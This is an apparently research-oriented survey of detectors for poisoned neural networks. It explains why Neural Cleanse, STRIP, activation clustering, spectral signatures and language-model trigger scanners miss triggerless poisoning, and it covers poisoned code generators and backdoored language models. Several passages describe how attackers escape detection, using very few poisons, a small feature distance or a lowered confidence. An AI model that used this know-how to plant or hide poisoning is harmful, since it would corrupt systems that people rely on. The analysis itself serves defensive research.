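Researchers built most detectors for poisoned networks to catch backdoors. Some search the trained network for a trigger or check incoming inputs for one. Others search the training data for the examples that taught the network to respond to the trigger. Searching for a trigger fails against triggerless poisoning because there is no trigger to find. Searching the training data can work, since triggerless poisons can also differ from the examples around them, but the difference is often too small, or confined to too few examples, for these methods to detect.

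### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, searches a finished classifier for a label that one small change, applied to any input, is enough to reach. If $\delta_k$ is the size of the smallest such change for label $k$, and a trigger of size $|T|$ leads to the infected label $y'$, then

$$\delta_{y'} \le |T| \ll \min_{k\ne y'} \delta_k$$

The defender doesn't know which label is infected, so the method estimates $\delta_k$ for each label in turn. It represents a possible trigger by a pattern $v$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image at each pixel:

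$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot v$$

Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern covers it completely. For each label $k$, the method then solves

$$\min_{m,\,v}\;\; \ell\big(F_\theta(x'),\,k\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{over the clean images } x \in X$$

The first term is small when the network labels the patched images $k$. The second term penalises large patterns, since $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, which equals the number of covered pixels if every value is 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern changes the label of more than 99% of the clean images.

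The search yields one pattern size $s_k$ for each label, and the remaining task is to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. The method uses an anomaly index based on medians, which a single extreme value can hardly shift:

$$a_k = \frac{|s_k - \operatorname{med}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot \operatorname{med}_j\,|s_j - \operatorname{med}(s)|}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median.

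Suppose a classifier has ten labels with pattern sizes of 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108 and 20. The median size is 99.5. The median distance from it is 4, or 5.93 after multiplying by the constant. The last label's size is 79.5 below the median, so its index is 79.5 / 5.93, or about 13.4, and the method flags it. If the last size is 98 instead of 20, the median size stays at 99.5 and the scaled median distance falls to 4.45. The highest index is then 1.9, for the label with size 108, and the last label has an index of 0.3.

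The method did well against backdoors in its original tests. Wang and colleagues ran it on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and on a clean counterpart of each. Every backdoored network had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. The method also flagged uninfected labels in two of the face-recognition networks, including 23 of the 1,283 labels in one of them. The pattern it recovers sometimes differs from the attacker's trigger. In one network, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found an equally effective pattern of size 311 in a different part of the image.

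Suppose an attacker has poisoned a traffic-sign classifier so that it labels one unaltered stop sign "speed limit". The search still returns a pattern for every label, but the poisoning does not help it find a smaller one for "speed limit". The pattern has to work on 99% of the clean images, and nearly all of them are far from the poisoned region, which is close to the target. Adding the target to $X$ would not help, because the network already gives it the infected label with an empty mask, so it adds almost nothing to the quantity that the search minimizes. The size for "speed limit" should therefore fall within the ordinary range, like the 98 in the example.

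The target image is itself a pattern that produces the poisoned label, but this gives that label no advantage over the others in the search. A mask of 1 everywhere replaces any input with the target, and the network then returns the poisoned label. The same method works for every label, even in a clean network, because the search can cover the whole input with an ordinary picture of that class. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, such a mask has a size of 1,024, so the size penalty steers the search away from it.

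If poisoning a whole class makes a network label all stop signs "speed limit", a stop sign needs no change to receive that label. A defender who ran the search separately for each pair of classes would notice this, but a defender with correctly labelled stop signs would already have noticed the network misclassifying them. If the poisoned class lies outside the network's task, like the aeroplanes in Guo and colleagues' traffic-sign model, $X$ contains no members of it, so the search has no starting point near the poisoned region.

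### ABS

ABS ("artificial brain stimulation"), published by Liu, Lee and colleagues in 2019, looks for the trigger inside the network. Its premise is that a backdoored network represents the trigger in one or a few neurons, and that strongly activating such a neuron pushes the output towards the infected label whatever the input. The method takes a few clean inputs, varies one neuron at a time while holding the others in its layer fixed, and records how each label's score changes. A neuron that raises the same label's score on all the inputs becomes a candidate. The method then searches for a pixel pattern that activates the candidate and adds this pattern to clean images. If most of them change to the suspected label, the method reports a backdoor.

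How the last layer learns may explain why a trigger ends up concentrated in this way. Each training step on a poisoned example strengthens the link between the infected label and the features that the example activates. In a typical backdoor attack, the poisoned examples show many different things and share only the trigger. Every poisoned example therefore strengthens the link from the trigger's features to the infected label, while clean examples partly cancel the changes to the links from other features.

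Poisons aimed at one target also share the target's features, but the network already uses those features for the target's true class. After feature collision, the target fish is labelled "dog" because of small weight changes across all the features it activates, while other fish still have enough evidence to be labelled "fish". Setting one of those features to a high value should not make the network label arbitrary images "dog". If a neuron did pass this stage, it would still fail the final check, because the attack did not create the required pattern, one that changes the label of most clean images.

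This reasoning applies to typical cases. A network may have a neuron that dominates one label for natural reasons, and ABS can then find a usable pattern even if the model is clean or was poisoned in an unrelated way. Such an alarm would reveal a real weakness but would not identify the attacker's target.

### STRIP

STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks inputs as they arrive at a deployed network. Its premise is that a trigger overrides everything else in the image. The method blends the incoming image with each of $N$ clean images and records the network's probabilities for the blends $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_N$. It then computes their average entropy, a measure of how widely the network spreads its probability over the labels:

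$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p_k(\tilde{x}_i)\,\log_2 p_k(\tilde{x}_i)$$

If a trigger survives the blending, the network confidently gives nearly every blend the infected label. A probability of 0.99 for one label and 0.01 for another gives an entropy of 0.08 bits. Blending an ordinary image with another removes much of its content, so the network tends to spread probability across several labels, and with ten labels the entropy can reach 3.3 bits. The defender measures the entropy of known clean inputs, chooses a threshold that few of them fall below, and rejects any input whose entropy is below it.

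When an attacker targets an unmodified stop sign, nothing in the image should survive blending better than the content of other photographs. The network mislabels the sign because its whole feature representation falls in the poisoned region, and blending in another picture moves the representation elsewhere. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that feature collision usually fails even if the target is only flipped left to right, and blending removes more of the image's detail than a flip does. The target's entropy should therefore look like that of a clean input, and STRIP will miss it. A wider poisoned region, such as one covering a whole class, would tolerate more blending, but so do the ordinary regions of classes the network knows well.

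### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) is based on the idea that a poisoned network gives the infected label to clean and poisoned examples for different reasons. For example, the network labels an ordinary speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of its appearance, and gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because of the combination of stop sign and sticker. This difference should be visible in the network's feature representations.

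Their method trains a network on the untrusted data, runs all the training examples through it and collects the activations of the last hidden layer. It divides these by label, compresses each set to a few dimensions and splits it into two clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that places examples in groups so as to minimise their squared distances from the group averages. This produces two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the label, so the method needs a further test. Chen and colleagues offer several:

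- Train a new network without one of the clusters, then use it to classify the examples that were left out. Divide the number that get their own label by the number that go to the most common other label. A ratio below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned.
- Compare the sizes of the clusters. Clean labels tended to split into roughly equal halves, while a poisoned label split into a large cluster and a small one.
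- Compute a silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for their three datasets, above which they treat the label as poisoned.

In experiments on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the clustering almost always separated the backdoor examples from the legitimate ones.

Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, rest on a similar premise. The method also takes the feature representations of all training examples with one label and subtracts their average. It then finds the direction in which the representations vary most, called the top singular vector, and scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. This works if the poisoned examples cause most of the variation along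 the top singular vector.

A short calculation shows what both methods require. Suppose a label has $n$ training examples, a share $\varepsilon$ of them poisoned, and let $D$ be the distance between the average feature representation of the poisoned examples and that of the clean ones. The gap between the two groups adds

$$n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,D^2$$

to the total squared distance of the examples from their common average. Suppose also that the clean examples have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ along their most variable direction and vary little along the line between the two groups. That line becomes the top singular vector only if $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2$. For *k*-means the alternative to isolating the poisons is to cut the clean examples in half. If they are normally distributed, this reduces the total by about $0.64\,n\sigma^2$, so the algorithm isolates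 the poisons only if $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ exceeds $0.64\,\sigma^2$.

| Poisoned share of the label's examples | Distance needed for spectral signatures | Distance needed for two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 901 | 30σ | 24σ |
| 1% | 10σ | 8σ |
| 10% | 3.3σ | 2.7σ |
| 20% | 2.5σ | 2.0σ |

These thresholds are rough, since real features are not normally distributed and activation clustering compresses them first. But they show two ways an attack can escape detection, the first of which is to use very few poisons. In Shafahi and colleagues' transfer-learning experiment, the training set had one poisoned dog image and 900 clean ones. The poison's features lie among those of the fish, so it is about as far from the other dogs as a fish is. Clustering would isolate it only if the network separated dogs from fish by about 24 standard deviations, much more than it needs to tell them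 apart.

The other way is to keep $D$ small, and then the number of poisons hardly matters. Geiping and colleagues altered only 1% of CIFAR-10, but all their poisons carry the infected label, which has 5,000 examples, so they make up 10% of it. A backdoor with that share would need a separation of only about three standard deviations to be detected. Detectors miss gradient matching because its poisons are not separated from clean images in feature space, and neither are feature-collision poisons once the victim trains every layer.

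The retraining test has a further weakness against clean-label poisons. A network trained without a cluster of gradient-matching poisons will mostly give them the label they already carry, because they are ordinary members of that class with small pixel changes. The ratio is therefore high, and the test treats the cluster as clean. Activation clustering can, however, catch mislabelled examples that have no trigger. If an attacker adds several hundred stop signs labelled "speed limit", they may well form a separate cluster, and a network trained without them will classify them as stop signs. The method depends on a group of examples that stands apart, which a trigger usually produces but crude triggerless poisoning can produce too.

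### Tests on code generators and summarisers

Most direct tests of these detectors on triggerless poisoning use language models. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studied models that write Python code from a description of a programming task. The poisoned examples keep the original description but replace the secure code with insecure code that does the same job. Improta fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5 on about 1,200 examples, of which 0% to 20% were poisoned, and then tried to find the poisoned ones.

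The results use the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The best score for spectral signatures was 0.34, on CodeT5+ with 20% of the data poisoned. Precision was 0.50 and recall 0.25, so the method found about 60 of the 240 poisoned examples and flagged as many clean ones. At the same poisoning rate, its score on CodeBERT was 0.02. The best score for activation clustering was 0.40, on AST-T5, also with 20% of the data poisoned.

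Both figures are even weaker than they look, because a detector that flagged every example in a dataset with 20% poison would have an F1 score of 0.33 (precision 0.2, recall 1). Spectral signatures at their best barely beat that, and activation clustering did only somewhat better. At 5% poison, spectral signatures scored at most 0.19. Improta regards 20% as unrealistically high and cites earlier work in which attacks succeeded with less than 3%.

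The detectors also raised alarms on clean data. Spectral signatures wrongly flagged about 10% of the examples in an unpoisoned dataset. Activation clustering classified 99% of the clean examples correctly in one version and only 39% in another, depending on how Improta compressed and grouped the activations. Splitting clean data into two clusters and treating one as poison will produce errors like these. The tests that Chen and colleagues apply after clustering are meant to prevent them, but Improta describes no such step.

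It is harder to tell how much of the failure comes from the missing trigger. Improta did not run the same detectors on the same models after a backdoor attack, so the study has no baseline for how well they work on code generators. Spectral signatures were also at a disadvantage because Improta took the features from the encoder, which reads the description, while the attack changes only the code. A poisoned example and its clean version have the same description, so they produce the same encoder output in any given model. The method could find poisoned examples only if their descriptions differed from the rest, for instance if more of them described code that handles passwords. A version that used features of the code might do better, although the insecure code would still have to form a distinct group.

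Improta also tried Semgrep, a program that scans source code for known insecure patterns without running it. It had an F1 score of 0.40 with 5% poison and 0.70 with 20%. At 5%, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples but also flagged 80 clean ones. Semgrep looks for the insecure code that the attacker wants the model to produce, not for a trigger or a separate group of examples, so the absence of a trigger doesn't affect it. However, it misses kinds of flaw that no rule covers, and it also flags insecure code that honest programmers wrote.

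In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) report a detection rate below 4% for Neural Cleanse, STRIP and activation clustering on models that summarise text. Their attacks change the training summaries, for example by reversing their sentiment, and leave the documents unmodified. The figure agrees with the reasoning above but is weak evidence. They mention it when explaining why they left these detectors out of their main comparison, and they don't describe how they adapted methods built around a fixed list of labels to models that write text. They also give no false positive rate, and a detector that flagged 4% of everything at random would reach the same detection rate.

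### Trigger reconstruction in language models

Sun and colleagues ran a better-controlled test using a scanner for language models that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues released in 2026. Text has no pixels to adjust gradually, as Neural Cleanse does, so this scanner relies instead on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples. It prompts the model to produce text under many settings and collects strings that recur. It ranks these as possible triggers by their effect on the model's attention (the weights with which the model draws on earlier tokens) and on its output probabilities. It then compares the model's responses with and without each candidate string in front of the prompt.

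Sun and colleagues ran the unmodified scanner on 18 models with task-level poisoning, eight clean fine-tuned models and four models with an explicit trigger. Each model generated text under 510 settings. The scanner flagged none of the 18 poisoned models. Their median detection score was 0.14, slightly below the clean models' median of 0.17. Excluding the trigger models, a clean model had the highest score.

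On two of the four models with triggers, the scanner ranked the true trigger first, with detection scores of 0.86 and 1.00. The trigger had appeared in 288 of the 510 generations from one model and 316 from the other. On the remaining two, the backdoor worked every time, but the trigger never appeared in the generated text, so the scanner could not extract it. The developers of those two models had computed the training loss only on the responses. This may have made the models less likely to memorise the prompts that contained the trigger, but Sun and colleagues note that the training also differed in other ways and draw no conclusion about the cause.

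A success rate of two in four is a weak basis for comparison, but the details of the 18 failures suggest that the scanner failed because these models had no trigger. Its first stage worked on them. It extracted text containing fragments of the planted content from all 18, and in seven cases the content itself was among the ten highest-ranked candidates. The next stage, which looks for a string that switches the behaviour on, failed. Sun and colleagues sorted the extracted strings without knowing which model had produced them and judged 15 to be possible triggers. All 15 came from the two models whose triggers the scanner had found.

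A model poisoned without a trigger can still respond to something like one, which the attacker did not plan and does not need. Among the 12 models whose planted content was a fixed name or sentence, Sun and colleagues found three in which putting some extracted string in front of prompts for other tasks made the content noticeably more common. In two of the three, the rate rose by more than 70 percentage points, even after they subtracted the effect of the same string on the base model. But the scanner did not flag these three models either, and no extracted string had such an effect on the other nine, so a defender cannot count on these accidental triggers.

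### Whether detection needs an assumption about the attack

All these detectors fail because each makes an assumption about triggers that the attack violates. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, by Khaddaj and colleagues, argues that it is impossible to build a detector that makes no assumptions about the attack. The argument is about backdoors, but it also applies to attacks without a trigger.

The same training set could come about in two ways. Many of the cats that people photographed may have happened to be wearing hats, or an attacker may have pasted the hats onto the pictures. If the resulting datasets are identical, networks trained on them in the same way also behave identically. A detector that receives only the data and the network must therefore raise an alarm with the same probability $a$ in both cases. Its false positive rate in the honest case is $a$, and its chance of missing the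 attack in the other case is $1-a$. These two error rates add up to 1 for any such detector, just as they do for a coin toss.

The argument also applies to adversarial poisoning, with labels in place of hats. Suppose all stop signs of one make are labelled "speed limit" in a dataset. An attacker may have relabelled them, or an annotator may have confused the two signs. The examples and the trained network are the same either way.

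What this proves is narrower than it may seem. It shows that no method can be right about every possible dataset without further information. It doesn't show that any particular attack is undetectable, because the two explanations need not be equally likely. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid S)}{P(\text{no attack}\mid S)} = \frac{P(S\mid \text{attack})}{P(S\mid \text{no attack})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})}$$

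where $S$ is the training set. The data tell the defender nothing only if both explanations would produce $S$ with the same probability, so that the first ratio on the right is 1. Hats on cats may come close to this. The pixel changes that gradient matching produces do not, since it is extremely improbable that camera noise on hundreds of photographs would happen to push a network towards mislabelling one particular stop sign. The difficulty there is practical. To recognise the pattern, the defender has to know which stop sign to test, or try a great many candidates. Even to call the pattern improbable is to assume something about what natural photographs look like.

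Khaddaj and colleagues accept that a detector needs an assumption, and theirs is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. From this assumption they derive a detection method with theoretical guarantees, which they tested on backdoors. The assumption is doubtful for adversarial poisoning. A trigger has to be strong because it must override whatever else is in an image, but poisons that only need to move one target across a nearby decision boundary can be much weaker.

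Other assumptions don't involve triggers. For example, a defender may know the right answer for some inputs. If a network labels stop signs "speed limit", it needs repair whether an attacker or a careless annotator caused the error. The argument about identical datasets is about where a feature came from, so a defender can still check whether the network's answers are correct. This check fails only where the defender has no examples or doesn't think to look, and an attacker with a single secret target relies on this.

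The argument assumes that the detector receives the same evidence whether the cause is poisoning or honest confusion, but a defender may also have a reference model trained on separately collected data. If an attacker relabelled the stop signs in one dataset and could not reach the other, the two networks will disagree about those signs. An honest confusion that is common among annotators would probably appear in both datasets, and the networks would then agree. This comparison works without a small pattern, a dominant neuron or a separate cluster of examples, but the attacker must not have poisoned both datasets, and the defender must be able to tell the disagreement caused by poisoning from the many disagreements between any two networks trained on different data.

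## Poisoned regions in a trained classifier

Guo and colleagues' PoisHygiene compares a suspect classifier with a reference model, label by label, to find the kind of disagreement that poisoning causes. They describe it as the first method to detect and repair adversarial poisoning in a trained model. It does not need the original training data or a guess about the target.

### Why poisoning should leave a region behind

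If a traffic-sign classifier is trained on data that includes aeroplanes labelled "speed limit", it learns to give that label to aeroplanes as well as to speed-limit signs. A reference network trained without the aeroplanes would not learn this association. The suspect network should therefore confidently label some inputs "speed limit" that the reference network confidently excludes from that class.

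Measurements by Guo and colleagues on handwritten digits and traffic signs support the view that the poisoned region overlaps little with the healthy one. Their poisoned networks gave the infected label to at least 96% of test pictures from the target class, while clean networks gave it to between 0.1% and 8%. The clean networks would have made this error more often if the two regions overlapped much.

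The region also has to be large enough for a search to find. Because the false label carried over to new aeroplane pictures, Guo and colleagues infer that the region is "vast" and that even an input crafted from random noise may reach it.

They then measured how differently clean and poisoned networks treat inputs inside the region. They trained a clean network, then continued training it on poisoned data until the attack worked at least 99% of the time. Next they generated 1,000 inputs whose features resembled those of the target class and which the poisoned network assigned the infected label. The largest loss for that label among these inputs was at most 0.3 under the poisoned network, but between 39 and 64 under the clean one. A loss of 39 corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-17}$.

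Reporting only the largest loss is a strict test for the poisoned network, because every other input had a lower loss. It is much weaker evidence about the clean network, where one input could have a loss of 46 while the other 999 have losses near 5. The experiment therefore shows that some inputs produce a very large gap between the networks, but not that most of the region does. The clean network's figure for traffic signs is exactly 64.34 under all three attacks, so these may not be separate measurements.

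### The search

Let $L_S(x,k)$ be the loss of the suspect network on input $x$ with label $k$, and let $L_R(x,k)$ be the loss of the reference model. For each label, PoisHygiene looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; L_S(x,k) - \lambda\,L_R(x,k)$$

The first term moves the input towards anything that the suspect classifies as $k$. The second moves it away from anything that the reference classifies as $k$. The reference's region for $k$ stands in for the suspect's healthy region, because nobody can separate the healthy and poisoned parts of a label within a single network. If $\lambda$ is 1, the objective equals $\log(p_R/p_S)$, where $p_S$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the suspect and the reference assign to $k$, so the search looks for the input that makes $p_S$ largest relative to $p_R$.

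The procedure for one label is as follows:

1. Start from an image of random noise. Change its pixels in small steps that raise $L_S$ until it exceeds 3, at which point the suspect gives the label a probability below 5%.
2. Change the pixels in small steps that lower $L_S - \lambda L_R$.
3. Stop and count a success as soon as $L_S$ is at most 0.1 and $L_R$ is at least half of the largest value it can reach. Count a failure if the permitted number of steps runs out first.
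4. Repeat from other noise images, 100 in all, and flag the label if more than half succeed.

The first step prevents an input from passing the test just because it started in a convenient place. A loss of 0.1 means the suspect gives the label a probability of 90.5%. The limit for the reference is relative because the largest loss varies between networks.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters because the second term can grow much more than the first can shrink. Guo and colleagues found that detection worked best when the two losses changed at about the same rate. To set $\lambda$, they run 1,000 steps that increase both losses together and adjust $\lambda$ until $L_S$ equals $\lambda L_R$. If this run ends with a loss of 20 under the suspect and 40 under the reference, $\lambda$ is 0.5.

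Suppose a defender now examines the label "speed limit" in the network poisoned with aeroplanes, with $\lambda$ at 0.5 and a largest reference loss of 60, so that $L_R$ has to reach 30. The first noise image has a 20% probability of being a speed-limit sign according to the suspect, which is a loss of 1.6. The preliminary steps raise it to 3.1, and the search begins. Three searches might end like this:

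| Search | $L_S$ | $L_R$ | $L_S - 0.5\,L_R$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | 34 | −16.9 | Success: the suspect is 92% sure of the label and the reference rules it out |
| Second | 0.04 | 1.2 | −0.6 | Failure: the reference also finds the label plausible |
| Third | 2.5 | 45 | −20.0 | Failure: the suspect gives the label a probability of only 8% |

The third search reached a better objective value than the first but still failed, because the reference loss outweighed everything else. A smaller $\lambda$ would make this less likely, but more searches would then end in the healthy region, as the second did.

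If 83 of the 100 searches succeed, the defender flags "speed limit". The successful images may look like noise to a person rather than like aeroplanes, so the defender learns which label is infected but not necessarily what the attacker wanted to target. For a clean label such as "yield", the same search should mostly fail. The German traffic-sign dataset that Guo and colleagues used has 43 labels, so a full examination takes 4,300 searches, but fewer may be enough. In repeated tests on a traffic-sign network poisoned with feature collision, they identified the infected label every time using seven crafted inputs per label.

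### One reference model or several

The test depends on how well the reference's healthy region covers the suspect's. Any gap in coverage makes a clean suspect appear to have a poisoned region. Guo and colleagues tested this with single reference models whose architecture differed from the suspect's. On handwritten digits, each of five references caught every infected network and flagged no healthy one. On CIFAR-10, each of five references caught every infected network but also flagged 70% to 80% of the healthy ones. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, which also used a single reference model, the false positive rate was 40%.

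Their remedy is to use $r$ reference models together:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; L_S(x,k) - \sum_{i=1}^{r}\lambda_i\,L_{R_i}(x,k)$$

The search now must find inputs that the suspect model accepts and that the reference models, taken together, reject. A quirk of one reference matters less if the others do not share it. One or two references were enough for digits, clothing and traffic signs, but CIFAR-10 and YouTube Faces, a dataset of 1,283 people's faces, needed four.

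Adding still more references hurt detection. With five or more, fewer than half of the searches on the infected labels of the two harder datasets succeeded, so the method would have missed those labels. Guo and colleagues explain that the combined healthy regions of so many networks become large enough to cover inputs near the poisoned region. The method therefore works on these datasets only within a narrow range of reference counts, which they found using networks they already knew to be clean or infected. Someone checking a downloaded network for a new task would have to guess the right number of references or train some poisoned networks to find it.

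### Results on five datasets

For each attack and dataset, Guo and colleagues examined ten infected and ten healthy networks. The table gives the share of searches that succeeded on the infected label, and each figure is the lowest among the ten infected networks. The searches used several reference models where the dataset required it.

| Dataset | StingRay | Feature collision | Mislabelled examples | False positive rate |
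|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Clothing | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 83% | 83% | 86% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51% | 51% | 56% | 10% |
| YouTube Faces | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21% |

Every share is above 50%, so the method detected all the infected labels, though on CIFAR-10 only by the smallest possible margin. If a label's true share is 51%, the count in 100 searches varies by about 5 between runs, and a repeat of the test would miss the label about 46% of the time, compared with about 13% at a true share of 56%. The three backdoor attacks that Guo and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 gave shares of 100%, so the narrow margin there is specific to adversarial poisoning.

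These CIFAR-10 figures are also hard to reconcile with another of their findings, that four to ten crafted inputs are enough for reliable detection on every dataset. If each search succeeds with a probability between 51% and 56%, the chance that more than half of ten searches succeed is only 40% to 53%. The networks in that experiment may have been easier cases than the worst of the ten in the table.

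The false positive rates are ambiguous because the paper applies the term to both clean networks and clean labels. If the rates refer to labels, the 10% rate on CIFAR-10 would mean that 65% of clean networks have at least one flagged label, assuming labels are flagged independently ($1-0.9^{10}=0.65$). On YouTube Faces, the 21% rate would flag about 270 people, too many to investigate one by one. If the rates refer to whole networks, they are more tolerable, but ten clean networks are too few to estimate them precisely. Even if a method flagged none of the ten, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound).

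Guo and colleagues also tested whether the reference models need to share training data with the suspect network. They split the 60,000 training images of digits into three separate parts, then trained two reference models on the first two parts and a poisoned network on the third. Detection worked as well as before, which is good evidence that shared training examples are unnecessary, though only for the easiest of the tasks. A similar test on CIFAR-10 changed little besides the random transformations of the images. The method had a success rate of 100% there with five reference models, which is puzzling given their warning that using five or more makes it miss infected labels.

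PoisHygiene checks each label separately, so an attacker cannot evade it by infecting many labels at once. Neural Cleanse looks for a label that stands out from the rest. In the PoisHygiene paper's tests on traffic signs, Neural Cleanse failed once 12 or more labels carried a backdoor, while PoisHygiene still found the infected labels.

An attacker who knows about the method could try to evade it. The threat model of Guo and colleagues gives the attacker full control over training, so the attacker could train the network to be only 80% sure of the infected label on the targeted inputs. The network would still misclassify those inputs every time, but the loss there would be 0.22, above the limit of 0.1. To succeed, the attacker would have to keep the confidence down throughout the region, because the search can settle on any input inside it.

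### Clean networks disagree too

The strongest reason to doubt PoisHygiene is that its test is not specific to poisoning. The test looks for an input that one network labels $k$ with confidence and another rejects. Between two clean networks, such an input is an adversarial example that fails to transfer, meaning it was crafted to fool one network and does not fool the other. These inputs are common, and PoisHygiene's search is unusually free to find them because it may change every pixel by any amount.

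Guo and colleagues rely on earlier findings that adversarial examples often transfer between healthy networks. This tendency alone does not prevent false alarms, because the search selects for the examples that do not transfer. When used singly, their reference models flagged 70% to 80% of healthy CIFAR-10 networks. To protect clean labels, the method requires the reference loss to be extreme and several references to be satisfied at once. With these requirements, the false alarm rate in their tests ranged from zero on digits to 21% on faces.

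Other research suggests that clean networks may also have suspicious regions. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) notes that networks can learn backdoor behaviour from benign data. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) gave image classifiers thousands of pictures from outside their task, and even clean classifiers assigned some labels much more often than others. They also cite work on identifying stolen models in which changing only the initial weights produced very different classification boundaries.

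The same experiment partly supports PoisHygiene. Many of the poisoned networks tended to assign the infected label to outside pictures in general, including those from classes that the attacker had not used. A network trained to give ships and flowers the same label may also give that label to pictures that resemble neither. This is independent evidence for Guo and colleagues' claim that poisoning with an outside class can create a large region. It also means that an infected label can look like a naturally receptive one, differing mainly in degree.

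A label may also be flagged when nobody has poisoned the classifier. If the developer of a traffic-sign classifier trained it on signs from several countries and the reference model was trained only on German ones, the suspect model will recognise signs that the reference model rejects. PoisHygiene would detect the extra region but could not determine whether anyone had planted it. The defender then needs someone to look at actual inputs, which is difficult when the search returns images that resemble noise.

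### How large the tested regions were

In PoisHygiene's experiments on adversarial poisoning, the target class always lay outside the classifier's task. The target was shirts for the digit classifier, the digit 7 for clothing, aeroplanes for traffic signs, and flowers for CIFAR-10. This favoured the attacker, because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of the target class. Guo and colleagues poisoned between 4% and 8% of the inputs to make the network misclassify at least 94% of the target class.

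The paper calls two of its attacks StingRay and Poison Frogs and reports using the original settings, but the original attacks had a different aim. As presented in 2018, Poison Frogs made a classifier mislabel one chosen test image, using either a single poison or about 50. Fifty poisons are 0.1% of a training set of 50,000 images, while 4% is 2,000 poisons. Using 40 times as many poisons to capture a whole class will create a far bigger region than moving a single image across a boundary.

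The difference matters because the search starts from noise and follows gradients. At the start, the gradient reflects how the network responds around the noise image. A large poisoned region can influence this response, but a small pocket around one photograph probably can't. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the search moves through 3,072 dimensions with nothing to direct it to the right photograph. Feature collision often fails on a mirror image of the target, which suggests that the pocket can be very small.

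An input that reaches the pocket might still fail the test, because the reference model must also give the infected label a loss of at least half the maximum, and an ordinary photograph may not produce one that high. Suppose a clean network gives a picture of a fish a one-in-a-million probability of being a dog, which is a loss of only 13.8 for "dog". In the experiment on 1,000 generated inputs, the maximum loss was between 39 and 64, so half the maximum could easily be 20 or more. The picture would then fail the test even though the attack had succeeded.

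The evidence therefore supports using PoisHygiene against a class-wide attack on inputs from outside the task. It doesn't show that PoisHygiene can rule out a single poisoned target or the gradient-matching attacks that appeared later in 2020. If a defender already suspects a particular image or class, running the network on it directly is simpler.

### Detectors based on sensitivity to perturbation

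Another group of detectors tests how easily small changes to an input can mislead the suspect network, on the assumption that a poisoned network is easier to mislead than a clean one. *Attack To Defend*, by Fares and Nandakumar, presents a method of this kind that needs only query access to the suspect network and a small set of clean images.

The defender first trains a reference model on those images, which in their tests were 2% of the training set. The defender then crafts adversarial examples against the reference, increasing the permitted change until almost all of them fool it, and sends the same examples to the suspect. If $A$ is the suspect's accuracy on the original images and $A'$ its accuracy on the altered ones, its sensitivity is

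$$S = \frac{A - A'}{A}$$

A network whose accuracy drops from 90% to 30% has a sensitivity of 0.67. Dividing by the original accuracy $A$ keeps the measure comparable between networks with different original accuracies. Fares and Nandakumar treat any network whose sensitivity is above a threshold as poisoned, and found that a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 worked for all their datasets.

PoisHygiene and this method use adversarial examples in opposite ways. PoisHygiene searches for inputs on which the suspect and reference models disagree and takes them as evidence of poisoning. This method takes it as evidence of poisoning when inputs crafted to fool the reference model transfer to the suspect model and cause errors there too.

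On digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the method correctly classified between 87% and 100% of the networks across seven kinds of attack, and wrongly flagged at most 6.8% of the clean ones. An older method called Cassandra starts from the same idea but trains a second classifier on many clean and poisoned networks. It did as well or nearly as well on some simple attacks, but on subtler ones its accuracy was often around 50% to 60%, not much better than guessing.

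Fares and Nandakumar also examined why poisoned networks might be more sensitive. They recorded the 10,000 neurons whose activations changed most when they added the trigger to an image, and the 10,000 that changed most when they altered the image adversarially. The two sets overlapped more in poisoned networks than in clean ones. Adversarial changes seem to act through the same path in the network as the trigger.

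All seven attacks use triggers, and the paper's definition of a poisoned model includes one. The paper does not test the method on adversarial poisoning, and its experiment on neurons gives little reason to expect the method to work there. A trigger has to create a path from almost any input to the infected label. Teaching a network that aeroplanes are speed-limit signs creates no such path from a stop sign, and teaching it that one particular stop sign is a speed-limit sign creates even less of one.

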